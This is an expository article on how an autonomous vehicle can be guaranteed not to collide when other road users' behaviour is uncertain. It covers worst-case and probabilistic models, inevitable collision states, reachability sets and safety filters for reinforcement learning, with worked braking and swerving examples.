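# Guaranteeing that an autonomous vehicle will not collide when the future is non-deterministic

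## Planning and control in a vehicle that cannot know what others will do

An autonomous vehicle's sensors measure where the surrounding cars, cyclists and pedestrians are and how fast they are moving, but not what they will do next. The vehicle has to steer, accelerate or brake before that becomes clear, so guaranteeing that it will not collide requires reasoning about several possible futures.

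Two cars are side by side at 25 metres per second on a stretch of motorway where the entry lane is also the exit lane. The car in the entry lane has to move onto the motorway, the other car has to leave it, and 200 metres of shared lane remain, or eight seconds' driving. A computer drives the car in the entry lane, which makes that car the ego vehicle, the usual name for the vehicle whose actions are being chosen. If the other driver speeds up, the ego vehicle should slow down and cross behind. If the other driver slows down, it should speed up and cross in front. If both slow down, they are still side by side, with less road left. Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2019), in *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*, call this traffic weaving, and chose it as a test case because each driver has to anticipate the other.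 A turn across oncoming traffic has the same structure. The vehicle may wait, creep forward or go, as Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, and the right choice depends on subtle cues from other people.

Some vocabulary helps here. The *state* is everything about the present that matters for predicting what comes next. For two weaving cars, Leung and colleagues get by with seven numbers: the other car's position relative to the ego vehicle (two numbers), its relative heading, its speed, the ego vehicle's forward and sideways speeds, and the rate at which the ego vehicle is turning. An *action* is what a driver or a computer does with the controls during one short step of time. If $x_k$ is the state at step $k$, $u_k$ the ego vehicle's action and $d_k$ whatever the other road users do, then a model of motion $f$ gives the next state:

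$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, d_k)$$

The ego vehicle's computer sets $u_k$ but does not control $d_k$. The *horizon* is the length of time that a claim about collisions covers, so a claim with a five-second horizon does not cover the sixth second.

A *committed plan* fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance, such as easing off for two seconds and then changing lanes, whatever happens. A *policy* is a rule that chooses each action based on what the sensors have detected so far. For example, it might have the vehicle cross behind another car if that car pulls ahead, or in front if it drops back. An engineer can write either one in full before the cars move, but a policy leaves open which actions will follow. *Sequential Decision Theory* (LaValle, 2020), a chapter in the online edition of a standard robotics textbook, explains that a fixed sequence is enough when actions have predictable results,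 but when they don't, a plan needs feedback from the state.

### Three ways to describe an unknown future

The simplest description is *deterministic*, with a single known value for every $d_k$. For example, we might know that the other car will hold its speed and change lanes in three seconds. Planning is then a geometry problem in space and time, and no other approach does better than a committed plan.

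A *non-deterministic* description gives the set $D$ of things others might do, but not how likely each one is. For example, another driver may brake at up to 10 m/s², accelerate at up to 3 m/s², or do anything in between. LaValle (2020), in *Nondeterministic vs. Probabilistic Models*, uses "nature" for whatever the robot doesn't control, and sums up the robot's position as "I have no idea what nature will do." This slightly overstates the robot's ignorance, since the robot knows $D$.

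A *stochastic* description adds a probability to each option. Somebody has watched many drivers in this situation, and nine in ten sped up.

Which description one picks can change what the robot ought to do, even when the physical scene stays the same. LaValle (2012), in *Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments*, has a thought experiment about this. A robot wants to reach a goal behind a wall with two openings, and a sliding door always blocks one of them. If the door switches sides at random with fixed probabilities, the robot should park at either opening and wait. If an adversary moves the door, no solution exists. A robot that keeps replanning towards whichever opening is free at the moment may run back and forth for ever. (With a timetable for the door, the deterministic case, the robot would simply arrive when its opening is free.)

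The rules for choosing an action differ accordingly. Let $L(u,d)$ be the cost of action $u$ when the others do $d$. Without probabilities, a cautious choice is the action whose worst outcome is least bad; with them, it is natural to take the action with the lowest average cost:

$$u^* = \arg\min_u \max_{d \in D} L(u,d) \qquad\text{or}\qquad u^* = \arg\min_u \mathbb{E}_d\,[L(u,d)]$$

In LaValle's small example, with three actions and three possible moves by nature, the worst-case rule selects the first action. The averaging rule selects the second if the probabilities of nature's moves are 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, but the first if they are 1/10, 4/5 and 1/10. Accurate probabilities therefore lead to better decisions on average, though inaccurate ones can lead to worse decisions.

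### Why a guarantee uses the set without the probabilities

A guarantee of no collision over $N$ steps means that none of the sequences $d_0, \dots, d_{N-1}$ that $D$ allows leads to a collision at any step. A single sequence that leads to a collision breaks the guarantee, however improbable that sequence is.

Minimising the average loss does not guarantee that a vehicle will avoid collisions. Suppose a planner treats a collision as equivalent to 10,000 seconds of delay, and some manoeuvre saves two seconds but ends in a collision once in 10,000 tries. The expected loss is one second and the gain is two, so the planner chooses the manoeuvre. A fleet that performs it a million times a day will have about a hundred collisions a day. With a larger finite penalty for collisions, the planner will still choose the manoeuvre if the probability of a collision is small enough.

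An engineer could instead keep the stochastic model and demand a collision probability of exactly zero. But then the probabilities have stopped doing any work: a future counts if its probability is above zero, and it makes no difference whether the figure is 0.9 or 0.000001. What is left is a list of possibilities, which is the non-deterministic description again. (Accepting some small, stated probability of collision is a different and weaker promise.)

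Leung and colleagues raise two more practical objections to planners that rely on probabilistic models of human drivers. The model may represent rare but dangerous behaviour badly, so the planner uses the wrong probability. Reasoning over the model also usually takes too much computation for the planner to react in time when a human does something unexpected.

Without probabilities, whoever writes the list $D$ must either include a rare event or leave it out, and both choices can cause problems. LaValle (2020), in *Concerns Regarding the Nondeterministic Model*, gives the example of a sonar that measures the distance to a wall but occasionally misses the echo and returns an infinite distance. If the engineer lists that error as possible, worst-case reasoning can always lead to the conclusion that the sonar is useless. If the engineer leaves it out, the "guaranteed" performance can fail in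 practice. In another example from the same text, a friend offers either one euro in cash or a cheque for a thousand that might bounce. Under the worst-case rule, you take the euro, even if the friend is rich and reliable. If any obstacle may be anywhere at any moment, LaValle remarks, "a robot could only panic." A useful $D$ has to be large enough to cover what people really do and small enough that the vehicle can still drive.

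LaValle also points out that the worst-case and probabilistic approaches are more similar than they look. For virtually any worst-case decision, one can find probabilities that would have produced the same choice, typically by giving the worst outcome a probability such as 0.999999. A critic can then ask what justifies that number. The objection is fair when someone is choosing a cheque, but it has less force against a guarantee, because a guarantee includes no claim about what is likely.

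### The layers of a driving system

Everything so far concerns uncertainty about the future. In *Planning Under Uncertainty*, LaValle (2020) distinguishes this from uncertainty about the present, where the sensors may be wrong about the other car's current position. In a vehicle, different pieces of software handle these two problems and run at different speeds.

Iberraken and Adouane (2023), in *Safety of autonomous vehicles*, list the standard parts as localisation, perception, decision-making, motion planning and control, and say that this modular design is the most common in industry. Perception turns camera images, radar returns and laser range measurements into an estimate of the state. Its errors affect the later layers, so if perception misses a cyclist, the planner will not account for the cyclist when it chooses a path.

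*A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) divides planning into a route to the destination, a behaviour such as following or yielding, and a short trajectory that carries out the behaviour. Route planning is close to solved, since a route does not depend on what the next car does. For the behaviour, *Self-Driving Cars* (2019) gives a decision horizon of about five seconds, or 125 metres at motorway speed. According to *Milestones in Autonomous Driving and Intelligent Vehicles Part II* (2023), the trajectory must also be short because the vehicle cannot react to risks beyond sensor range.

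The low-level controller makes the vehicle follow that trajectory. It compares the vehicle's position with the planned one and adjusts steering and braking to close the difference. Some difference always remains, partly because, as *Vehicular Safety Applications and Approaches* (2022) explains, the software's model of the vehicle is never quite accurate. Finally, the actuators, which are motors and hydraulics, turn the wheels and press the brakes. They take time to respond, and the grip of the tyres limits what they can achieve.

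The planner is slow mostly because it has to account for other road users. Suppose it considers five actions for the ego vehicle and five for one other car at each half-second step over three seconds. That makes 25 combinations per step and 25⁶, or about 244 million, over the six steps. Real planners avoid listing them all, but the work still grows quickly with the horizon and the number of road users. Planners reduce the work by using a coarse model of the ego vehicle. In the system that Leung and colleagues describe, the controller uses a detailed model of tyres and friction, but its usual task is to follow a curve without considering other drivers. It can solve that problem in about a hundredth of a second.

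At 25 metres per second, a vehicle travels about eight metres between plans if its planner updates three times a second, and 25 centimetres between control steps if its controller runs at a hundred steps a second. The planner takes the other driver into account but may respond too late to a sudden swerve. The controller is quick enough but does not look far enough ahead to tell whether the next second's steering will leave the vehicle unable to avoid a collision. It is therefore unclear which of the two should ensure safety, and Leung and colleagues start from this problem.

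Machine learning has blurred the boundaries between layers. In an *end-to-end* system, engineers train one network, or several joined together, to go from sensor data to driving. The modular design has still been widely used in industry, according to *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026). The boundary between planner and controller has blurred less than the others. Guan and colleagues find that end-to-end systems in research now mostly output a trajectory rather than steering and throttle commands. Other software can check the trajectory for collisions before a separate controller tracks it.

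*Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) partly describes the system that Waymo uses daily in its driverless taxis. A fast component fuses sensor data, and a slower vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, handles odd situations such as a burning car beside a clear lane. Both feed another network that predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) states that vision-language models are too slow for real-time control, and that a separate onboard layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. The split between fast and slow components comes before the trajectory is generated, so it differs from the split between planner and controller, though slow computation is the reason for both. Waymo also has a commercial interest in defending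 this design. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's vice president of onboard software warns of the risks in competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems.

### What a guarantee is conditional on

Every guarantee of this kind rules out a collision before the horizon only if the vehicle moves as the model $f$ describes and the others stay within $D$, and either condition can fail.

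Suppose an autonomous vehicle (the ego vehicle) is following a car, both at 20 m/s. The car in front can brake at no more than 10 m/s², so it needs at least 20 metres to stop. The ego vehicle has a response time of half a second (the delay between an event on the road and the vehicle's changed motion) and then brakes at 8 m/s², so it needs 10 metres plus 25, or 35 in total. A gap of 15 metres is therefore provably just enough. But if the car in front hits a stationary lorry and stops dead, the ego vehicle needs a gap of all 35 metres. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't cover this case because the lorry was outside $D$. If instead the ego vehicle's worn brakes manage only 6 m/s², it needs about 43 metres to stop and a gap of about 23, and the error is in $f$.

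Regulators and standards bodies have begun to choose these bounds. *Overview of IEEE 2846* (IEEE, 2022), a presentation by the engineering association that wrote the standard, cites a German rule that lets an automated vehicle assume that the cars ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². For each of several common situations, such as following, crossing paths and blocked views, the standard names the quantities a developer must bound, including speed, braking, sideways acceleration and response time. The bounds are to cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which the standard defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence." Frequencies therefore still matter when someone decides which behaviours the bounds should cover.

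The top speed a vehicle assumes for pedestrians greatly affects how it must drive. The measurements that IEEE collected include a top walking speed of 1.8 metres per second, a top jogging speed of 4.0, and 12.4 for someone running across at an intersection. In two seconds, people moving at these speeds would cover 3.6, 8 and about 25 metres. A vehicle that allowed for the fastest runner would have to treat everyone within 25 metres of its path as able to reach it within two seconds. One that allowed only for walkers could drive past a busy pavement normally, but its guarantee would not cover a child who runs.

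According to IEEE's *WG: VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*, the home page of the group behind the standard, both the 2022 text and its 2025 amendment exclude prediction and perception errors from their scope, and the standard does not guarantee the safety of the overall system in all scenarios.

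## Actions that guarantee collision, guarantee safety, or guarantee neither

For a given motion model $f$ and set $D$ of actions other road users might take, each action available to the ego vehicle falls into one of three classes. Some actions lead to a collision no matter what anyone does next. Some leave the ego vehicle a way to avoid a collision no matter what the others do. For the rest, whether the ego vehicle can avoid a collision depends on what the others do.

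### The definitions

Let $C$ be the set of states that count as collisions. *Model Predictive Instantaneous Safety Metric* (2020), for example, includes every state in which another road user is within a fixed distance of the ego vehicle. Let $T$ be the horizon in steps, $u$ the action taken now, and $\pi$ a way of continuing that begins with $u$. The set $D_T$ contains every sequence of behaviour $d = (d_0, \dots, d_{T-1})$ that other road users might produce over the horizon. Let $x_k$ be the state after $k$ steps if the ego vehicle follows $\pi$ and the others follow $d$.

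The action $u$ *guarantees a collision* within $T$ if

$$\forall \pi \;\; \forall d \in D_T \;\; \exists k \le T : \; x_k \in C$$

In words, a collision happens at some step under every way of continuing and every behaviour of the others. The action *guarantees safety* over $T$ if

$$\exists \pi \;\; \forall d \in D_T \;\; \forall k \le T : \; x_k \notin C$$

An action guarantees safety if at least one continuation avoids a collision under every behaviour in $D_T$. An action *guarantees neither* if at least one combination of a continuation and a behaviour avoids a collision, but every continuation leads to a collision under some behaviour.

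The safety test depends on the best available continuation, so an action can pass even if keeping it up would cause a collision. For example, driving straight at a parked lorry guarantees safety as long as enough road remains to brake afterwards.

Logicians use the same split for goals of any kind. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2025) calls a strategy winning if it reaches the goal against every behaviour of the environment, pending if it does so against some behaviours but not all, and losing otherwise. It then classes each situation by the best strategy available in it. An action is likewise classed by its best continuation, so it guarantees safety if at least one continuation is winning, and guarantees a collision only if all of them are losing.

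So far $\pi$ could be a committed plan or a policy. *Model Predictive Instantaneous Safety Metric* requires a committed plan, a sequence of actions that avoids a collision however the others behave. *Lagrangian Approximations for Stochastic Reachability of a Target Tube* (2018) requires a policy, a feedback controller that works against the worst disturbance. Every committed plan is also a policy (one that does not depend on sensor readings), so allowing policies can only add to the actions that guarantee safety.

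The same actions guarantee a collision whether we consider committed plans or policies. If a policy avoids a collision under some behaviour $d$, the actions it takes in that case form a committed plan that also avoids a collision under $d$. Any action that becomes safe when we allow policies must therefore have guaranteed neither a collision nor safety before.

### More possible futures, and a longer horizon

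If the future is known, $D_T$ contains a single sequence, so "every behaviour" and "some behaviour" mean the same thing. The two tests then become exact opposites, because either some continuation avoids the collision or none does. Every action therefore guarantees either safety or collision.

If the engineer adds behaviours to $D$, such as pedestrians who sprint, some actions may lose their guarantee of safety or of collision, because each guarantee must hold for every $d$ in $D$. No action can gain either guarantee. Adding behaviours as a precaution can therefore increase the number of actions that guarantee neither, but cannot reduce it.

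As the horizon $T$ grows, the class of actions that guarantee a collision can only grow, and the class that guarantees safety can only shrink. An action that guarantees a collision within two seconds also guarantees one within five, and an action that guarantees safety for five seconds also guarantees it for the first two. The number of actions that guarantee neither can go up or down, because this class gains actions that no longer guarantee safety and loses actions that now guarantee a collision.

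Calling an action "safe" therefore means little without a time horizon. A car at 20 m/s travels two metres in a tenth of a second, so almost any action is safe for that long.

### An obstacle about to move left or right

A car drives at 20 m/s down the middle of a narrow road. Ahead, an obstacle is about to move into the left or the right half and stay there, and nothing yet shows which. If the car stays in the middle, it will hit the obstacle either way. The car drives straight on until it begins to brake, swerve left or swerve right. It cannot combine these manoeuvres, and it must complete whichever it begins.

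Braking to a stop from 20 m/s at 8 m/s² takes $20^2/(2 \times 8) = 25$ metres. A swerve has to shift the car 2 metres sideways, which at a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s² takes $\sqrt{2 \times 2/4} = 1$ second, or 20 metres of forward travel. Suppose the horizon is three seconds, the obstacle is near enough to reach in that time, and a way of continuing means a committed plan.

| Distance to the obstacle | Braking now | Swerving now, to either side |
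|---|---|---|
| 25 m or more | guarantees safety | guarantees neither |
| 20 m to just under 25 m | guarantees a collision | guarantees neither |
| Under 20 m | guarantees a collision | guarantees a collision |

At 30 metres, driving straight on for another quarter of a second also guarantees safety, because the car will then have exactly the 25 metres it needs to brake.

At 24 metres, braking comes one metre short. The car reaches the obstacle after two seconds, at $\sqrt{20^2 - 2 \times 8 \times 24} = 4$ m/s, whichever half the obstacle is in. A swerve to the right works if the obstacle goes left, but if the obstacle goes right the car hits it at about 20 m/s. Driving on for a moment before swerving does not help a committed plan, which has to fix the side in advance. (A policy could wait to see which way the obstacle goes and then swerve the other way, provided the car responds quickly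 enough.)

At 18 metres, the car hits the obstacle even if it swerves to the correct side. It moves only 1.62 metres sideways in the 0.9 seconds it has, so 38 centimetres of its width still hit the obstacle.

The case at 24 metres also shows how much can depend on the horizon:

- Over one second, every action guarantees safety, because the car cannot cover 24 metres in that time.
- Over a second and a half, a swerve guarantees neither, since a car that swerves to the wrong side hits the obstacle after 1.2 seconds. Braking still guarantees safety, because the car has covered only 21 metres.
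- Over two seconds or more, braking guarantees a collision.

A planner with a horizon of 1.5 seconds would thus choose braking as the only action that guarantees safety within that horizon, and the car would hit the obstacle half a second after the horizon ends. A horizon of 2.5 seconds, the time the car needs to stop, prevents this mistake here, because nothing more can happen once the car has stopped and the obstacle has settled.

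### A certain collision can be the least harmful choice

At 24 metres, braking is the only manoeuvre that guarantees a collision, but most passengers would probably prefer it. Braking leads to an impact at 4 m/s, while swerving to the wrong side leads to one at 20 m/s, with 25 times the energy. If we take energy as a rough measure of harm, swerving does less harm on average only if the car picks the correct side more than 96% of the time. Under the worst-case rule, the car brakes, and no probabilities are needed to apply it. But if the car first discards every action that guarantees a collision, only the swerves remain.

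The three classes don't account for how bad a collision is. Some safety software has the same limitation. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a tool that calculates each action's risk, defined as the probability of eventually breaking a safety rule if the best possible choices follow. If the rule is "no collision" and the obstacle is equally likely to go either way, braking at 24 metres has a risk of 1 and each swerve has a risk of 0.5, so the tool would rate the swerves as safer. The tool can also treat other actors as adversaries, in which case all three manoeuvres have the same risk of 1.

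The same gap affects judgements of blame. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for when an agent has no excuse for a bad outcome. The agent must have had an alternative that would have prevented the outcome this time, and that does at least as well as the agent's choice against every behaviour of the environment. Suppose the car brakes at 24 metres and the obstacle goes left. Swerving right would have avoided the collision. It also does at least as well as braking in every future, because braking from that distance always ends in a collision. By this test the car has no excuse, even though braking limited the impact to 4 m/s.

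The fault here is in what we told the test to count as bad. If only impacts above 5 m/s belong to $C$, braking at 24 metres guarantees safety and the objection disappears. (The word "safety" then covers a car that does hit something.)

### Unproved safety and proved danger

An action can fail to guarantee safety without guaranteeing a collision. At 24 metres, neither swerve guarantees safety, but one of them will miss the obstacle. Proving that an action guarantees a collision is much harder, because every continuation must end in a collision whatever the obstacle does. In ordinary usage, "unsafe" covers both cases.

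The same ambiguity affects descriptions of states. The *avoid set* contains the states from which other road users could force a collision within the horizon, however well the ego vehicle reacts. If the ego vehicle may use policies, a state is outside the avoid set exactly when at least one action guarantees safety. A state inside the set may not lead to a collision, because the other road users may never act in a way that causes one. Below 20 metres in the example, the ego vehicle is in an *inevitable collision state*, from which all its future trajectories end in a collision.

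Papers vary in how carefully they describe the avoid set. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a tutorial on the standard way of computing such sets, calls the set's states "potentially unsafe". Its example is two aircraft that must stay five miles apart, with one pilot's choices treated as a worst-case disturbance. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) is equally careful, and describes states from which the disturbance "can force" the system to fail. But *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes them as states from which the system is "guaranteed to enter a failure set". *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) says the system will "inevitably" fail, though it adds that this is under a worst-case disturbance. That qualification is important on a road, because most other drivers are also trying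 to avoid a collision.

The order of the quantifiers can also change which states belong to the set. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* includes a state if, for every choice of controls, some disturbance leads to failure. *Negotiation-Aware Reachability-Based Safety Verification for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Scenarios* (2021) includes a state only if a single disturbance leads to failure under every choice of controls. Read literally, the two definitions disagree about the car at 24 metres. Each committed plan fails in at least one future, so the car is in the first set. But no single move by the obstacle causes a collision under every plan, because swerving right avoids a move to the left and vice versa, so the car is outside the second set. Both papers use the same mathematical method, so they may differ only in notation and not in what their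 software computes. Even so, implementing the second formula as written would produce a set that omits states where no committed plan is safe.

### Filters for learning agents

In *reinforcement learning*, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Some errors would wreck a car or a drone, so engineers often put a filter, or *shield*, between the agent and the controls. The shield checks each proposed action and blocks or replaces any that fail the check.

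*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveys 47 works on filters that give hard guarantees. It describes the core of such a filter as a function that returns 1 if it has verified an action as safe and 0 otherwise. The paper states that the filter may reject a safe action but never accepts an unsafe one, yet it later uses "unsafe actions" to mean all actions that received a 0. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018), which tests a filter in a simple model of adaptive cruise control, also acknowledges that its checks can raise false alarms. It accurately describes actions outside the verified set as "unverified and possibly unsafe".

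The filter may give an action a 0 for several reasons. The action may guarantee a collision, or its outcome may depend on what other road users do. A policy might keep the vehicle safe after the action, but the filter checks only committed plans. Or a committed plan would keep the vehicle safe, but the filter's calculation is too coarse to confirm it. To keep the computation manageable, engineers usually replace the exact set of reachable states with a simpler, larger one. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, warn that the true set of admissible states may be much larger than the one they can certify, because they use such approximations and simple backup controllers.

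The meaning of a rejection also depends on how the filter checks for collisions. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) summarises an earlier filter by Krasowski and others for lane changes on motorways. The filter calculates everywhere the surrounding vehicles could be and blocks any lane change that overlaps with those areas. An overlap shows only that some behaviour of the other vehicles could lead to a collision. In tests on recorded traffic, the agent with the filter had no collisions and learned much faster than one that explored without it.

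Iberraken and Adouane's survey describes another check, which tests whether the positions the ego vehicle could reach overlap with those another vehicle could reach. An overlap is a much weaker sign of danger, because a single combination of the two vehicles' possible movements is enough to produce one. In the example, the car at 40 metres from the obstacle could reach it within three seconds, so the check would report a possible collision even though braking guarantees safety. This fits the survey's finding that such checks often rate planned paths as unsafe.

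A filter can also be too permissive. *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (2025) predicts the ego vehicle's motion after a proposed action and checks it for collisions with the predicted motions of surrounding vehicles. If the filter uses only one prediction for each vehicle, it treats the future as known, so every action appears to guarantee either safety or collision. An action that guarantees neither will pass if the predicted future contains no collision, so passing the filter does not guarantee safety against everything in $D$.

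When the possible behaviours are very varied, a strict filter may reject every action. Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019) make this point in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, which studies a left turn across the paths of a car and a pedestrian. The filter may reject an action only because it cannot rule out a collision. Instead of a hard constraint, they set a minimum probability of avoiding a collision and call the actions that meet it "acceptable". Pranger and Könighofer use "safe" for actions whose risk is below a threshold. In one of their code examples, the threshold is a 5 per cent risk of failure over 15 steps. Their "safe" means guaranteed safe only if the threshold is zero and the other actors are adversaries. They also tested this case with an agent that had to cross a small grid without being caught. With the filter, the agent quickly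 learned to reach its goal and evade its opponent, while an agent without one kept getting caught.

### What the agent learns from a rejection

Confusing the two kinds of rejection does the most harm when engineers use rejections as a training signal. In their 2022 benchmark, Krasowski and colleagues found that training improved when they subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward each time the filter engaged. Their tasks were to balance a pendulum and to stabilise a small simulated drone, with no other road users whose choices could decide the outcome, so it is unclear whether the finding would hold in traffic. At 24 metres in the example, the filter returns 0 for braking and for both swerves, so the agent gets the same penalty for each and learns nothing from it about the difference between an impact at 4 m/s and one at 20 m/s. Research on provably safe learning usually assumes that such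 situations do not arise. For example, *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that a sequence of safe actions exists from every safe state.

Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* that penalties combined with overly cautious assumptions can discourage an agent from exploring safe actions. They tested how much the assumptions matter by flying a small drone through a model canyon in their laboratory. The canyon narrows along the flight path, and air from the rotors bounces off its walls and pushes the drone about. A filter checked each action the learning agent proposed. If the filter rejected an action, a conventional controller flew the drone instead and the agent skipped that training step.

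In five flights, the filter used fixed worst-case limits on the disturbance from the air. In five others, it estimated the limits from the drone's recent experience. In the canyon, the filter with fixed limits rated 24.99 per cent of actions as safe on average, and the filter with estimated limits rated 63.1 per cent as safe. The canyon was the same for both, so many of the extra rejections probably resulted from the assumed limits rather than real danger, and each one took away a chance for the agent to learn.

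The looser filter gives a weaker guarantee. Its limits are the average predicted disturbance plus or minus three standard deviations, so the guarantee depends on the air behaving roughly as it has so far. Hadjiloizou and colleagues note that it would not cover a sudden push from a person. Estimating the limits makes $D$ smaller, so some actions that guaranteed neither collision nor safety now guarantee safety, but only against the smaller $D$.

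A second test could separate some of the rejected actions. Software can show that an action does not guarantee a collision by finding one continuation and one behaviour of the others that together avoid it. At 24 metres, swerving right while the obstacle goes left is such a pair. Braking has no such pair, but proving that none exists generally requires checking every combination, so a quick search that finds none is inconclusive. A practical filter could therefore report three results: proved safe, known to have at least one possible collision-free outcome, and undecided. The agent's designers could then set a different penalty for each.

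## Why there may be no action that rules out a collision

At 24 metres from the obstacle that might go left or right, the car had no committed plan that guaranteed safety. At 30 metres it had one, because it could still brake in time. A vehicle that knows how everyone else will move can avoid collisions by never leaving the states that have a safe action. But if other drivers may do whatever their cars are capable of, a busy road may have no such states.

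### When every trajectory ends in a collision

The known future is the easier case, and its central idea is the inevitable collision state, which the car was in below 20 metres. Fraichard and Asama (2004), in *Inevitable collision states*, introduced the term. Let $\Phi$ be the set of all control sequences of unlimited duration that the vehicle can carry out, and let $\varphi(s,t)$ be the state at time $t$ if it starts from $s$ and follows $\varphi$. Then $s$ is an inevitable collision state if and only if

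$$\forall \varphi \in \Phi \;\; \exists t : \; \varphi(s,t) \text{ is a collision state at time } t$$

*The region of inevitable collision* (LaValle, 2020) gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h towards a large wall two metres away. The vehicle has not hit the wall yet, but its momentum makes the collision unavoidable.

The region that LaValle describes grows with the square of the speed, because stopping from speed $v$ with a maximum deceleration of $a$ takes $v^2/2a$ metres. If the maximum deceleration is 8 m/s², the stretch of road in front of a wall where a collision is unavoidable is about 6 metres long at 10 m/s, 25 metres at 20 m/s and 100 metres at 40 m/s. For a stationary vehicle, the region is just the wall itself. The region extends only towards an approaching vehicle, so a car driving away from the wall is outside it at any speed.

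When the vehicle can also steer, the region of inevitable collision can have a more complex shape. LaValle imagines a small aeroplane that flies into a cave with a complicated network of corridors. If the cave has no way through, all of it belongs to the region, and so does the air outside from which the plane can no longer avoid the entrance. A car that cannot reverse out of a dead-end alley is also trapped, but it is not in an inevitable collision state because it can stop and stay there.

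From any state outside the region, the vehicle can follow at least one trajectory that never leads to a collision, and every state along that trajectory is also outside the region. A vehicle that starts outside can therefore stay outside forever, provided it correctly predicts how the obstacles will move.

Two obstacles together can be worse than either alone. Put the car 22 metres from an obstacle that fills the left half of the road, at 20 m/s. It cannot stop in time, but it can swerve right. If the obstacle fills the right half, it can swerve left. With one obstacle in each half, it will crash. A program that checks for inevitable collisions has to combine its results in the correct order to notice this, as Bekris explains in *Avoiding Inevitable Collision States*, a review of such methods. For each manoeuvre $\gamma$, the program collects the states from which $\gamma$ hits any of the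 obstacles $O_i$. It then keeps only the states that turn up for every manoeuvre:

$$\text{ICS} = \bigcap_{\gamma} \; \bigcup_i \; \text{ICS}(O_i, \gamma)$$

Bekris mentions a faster method that finds the inevitable collision states for each obstacle separately and then merges the results. This method would classify the car at 22 metres as safe.

No program can try every trajectory, since there are infinitely many and each is infinitely long. Most programs try a few escape manoeuvres and label a state an inevitable collision if all of them fail. This is cautious, but it can mislabel many states from which the vehicle could escape. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* (Bouguerra, Fraichard and Fezari, 2015) warns that with badly chosen manoeuvres, most states may be labelled inevitable collisions. Braking is a good choice when the obstacles are stationary. An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air,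 so programs have it circle, which may not work in a narrow corridor. *Determining states of inevitable collision using reachability analysis* (Lawitzky, Nicklas and colleagues, 2014) computes with whole sets of reachable states instead of a sample of manoeuvres, and gives an algorithm for surroundings where nothing else moves.

### What a short horizon misses

Fraichard argues in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety* (2007) that a vehicle planning its motion has to consider its own dynamics, the future motion of the objects around it, and an unlimited time horizon. If it neglects any of these, it can enter an inevitable collision state without detecting it.

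A car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop. If it is five metres from a wall, it cannot stop in time, but a planner that ignores the car's dynamics would accept that position because nothing occupies it.

If the wall is replaced by a car coming the other way at 10 m/s on a single-track road, stopping is no longer enough, because the oncoming car would drive into the stationary one. If the oncoming car never slows, the ego vehicle has to stop and then reverse until it matches the other's speed. Fraichard's formula for the gap this requires is $(v + v_b)^2/2a$, where $v_b$ is the oncoming speed. The result is about 56 metres, but a planner that treated the oncoming car as parked would allow only 25.

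The horizon is the requirement that planners most often neglect to save computation time. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, 30 metres from a wall across the whole road, and its planner looks one second ahead and updates every half second. Continuing at the same speed covers 20 metres in that second, so the planner finds no collision and accepts the plan. Half a second later, the wall is 20 metres away and the car is in an inevitable collision state. The planner still finds a collision-free plan, because braking covers only 16 metres in the next second. The car brakes as hard as it can and hits the wall at about 9 m/s. If it had started braking at 30 metres, it could have stopped five metres short of the wall.

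As before, a horizon equal to the 2.5-second stopping time would have prevented this, and Fraichard accepts such a horizon wherever nothing else moves. With moving objects, no fixed horizon is long enough in general. For example, a runaway lorry might follow the ego vehicle through a single-lane tunnel at 31 m/s when the ego vehicle can do at most 30 m/s. If the lorry starts 60 metres behind, it will catch the ego vehicle within a minute. If it starts 600 metres behind, it will take up to ten minutes. In both cases, if the tunnel is long enough, the collision is inevitable from the start.

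All of this assumes that the vehicle knows the future. Fraichard reasons that a vehicle with imperfect information needs everything it would need with perfect information.

### The boxed-in car

Drop that assumption, and the problem gets worse. The argument that no action may guarantee safety has four premises:

1. Other road users may do anything that is physically possible for them.
2. The ego vehicle can brake, accelerate and steer only so hard.
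3. The horizon is long enough for the others to reach the ego vehicle.
4. There are enough of them, in the right places, to close every exit.

If all four conditions hold, there is some behaviour in $D$ under which every continuation available to the ego vehicle leads to a collision, so no action guarantees safety.

*An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019), which describes a collision-avoidance method from the chip company NVIDIA, illustrates this with a car in the middle of a queue. The car in front brakes while the car behind keeps accelerating. The car in the middle can't steer out of the way if there are also vehicles on both sides. The paper concludes that nobody can guarantee there will be no collisions if other road users may do anything.

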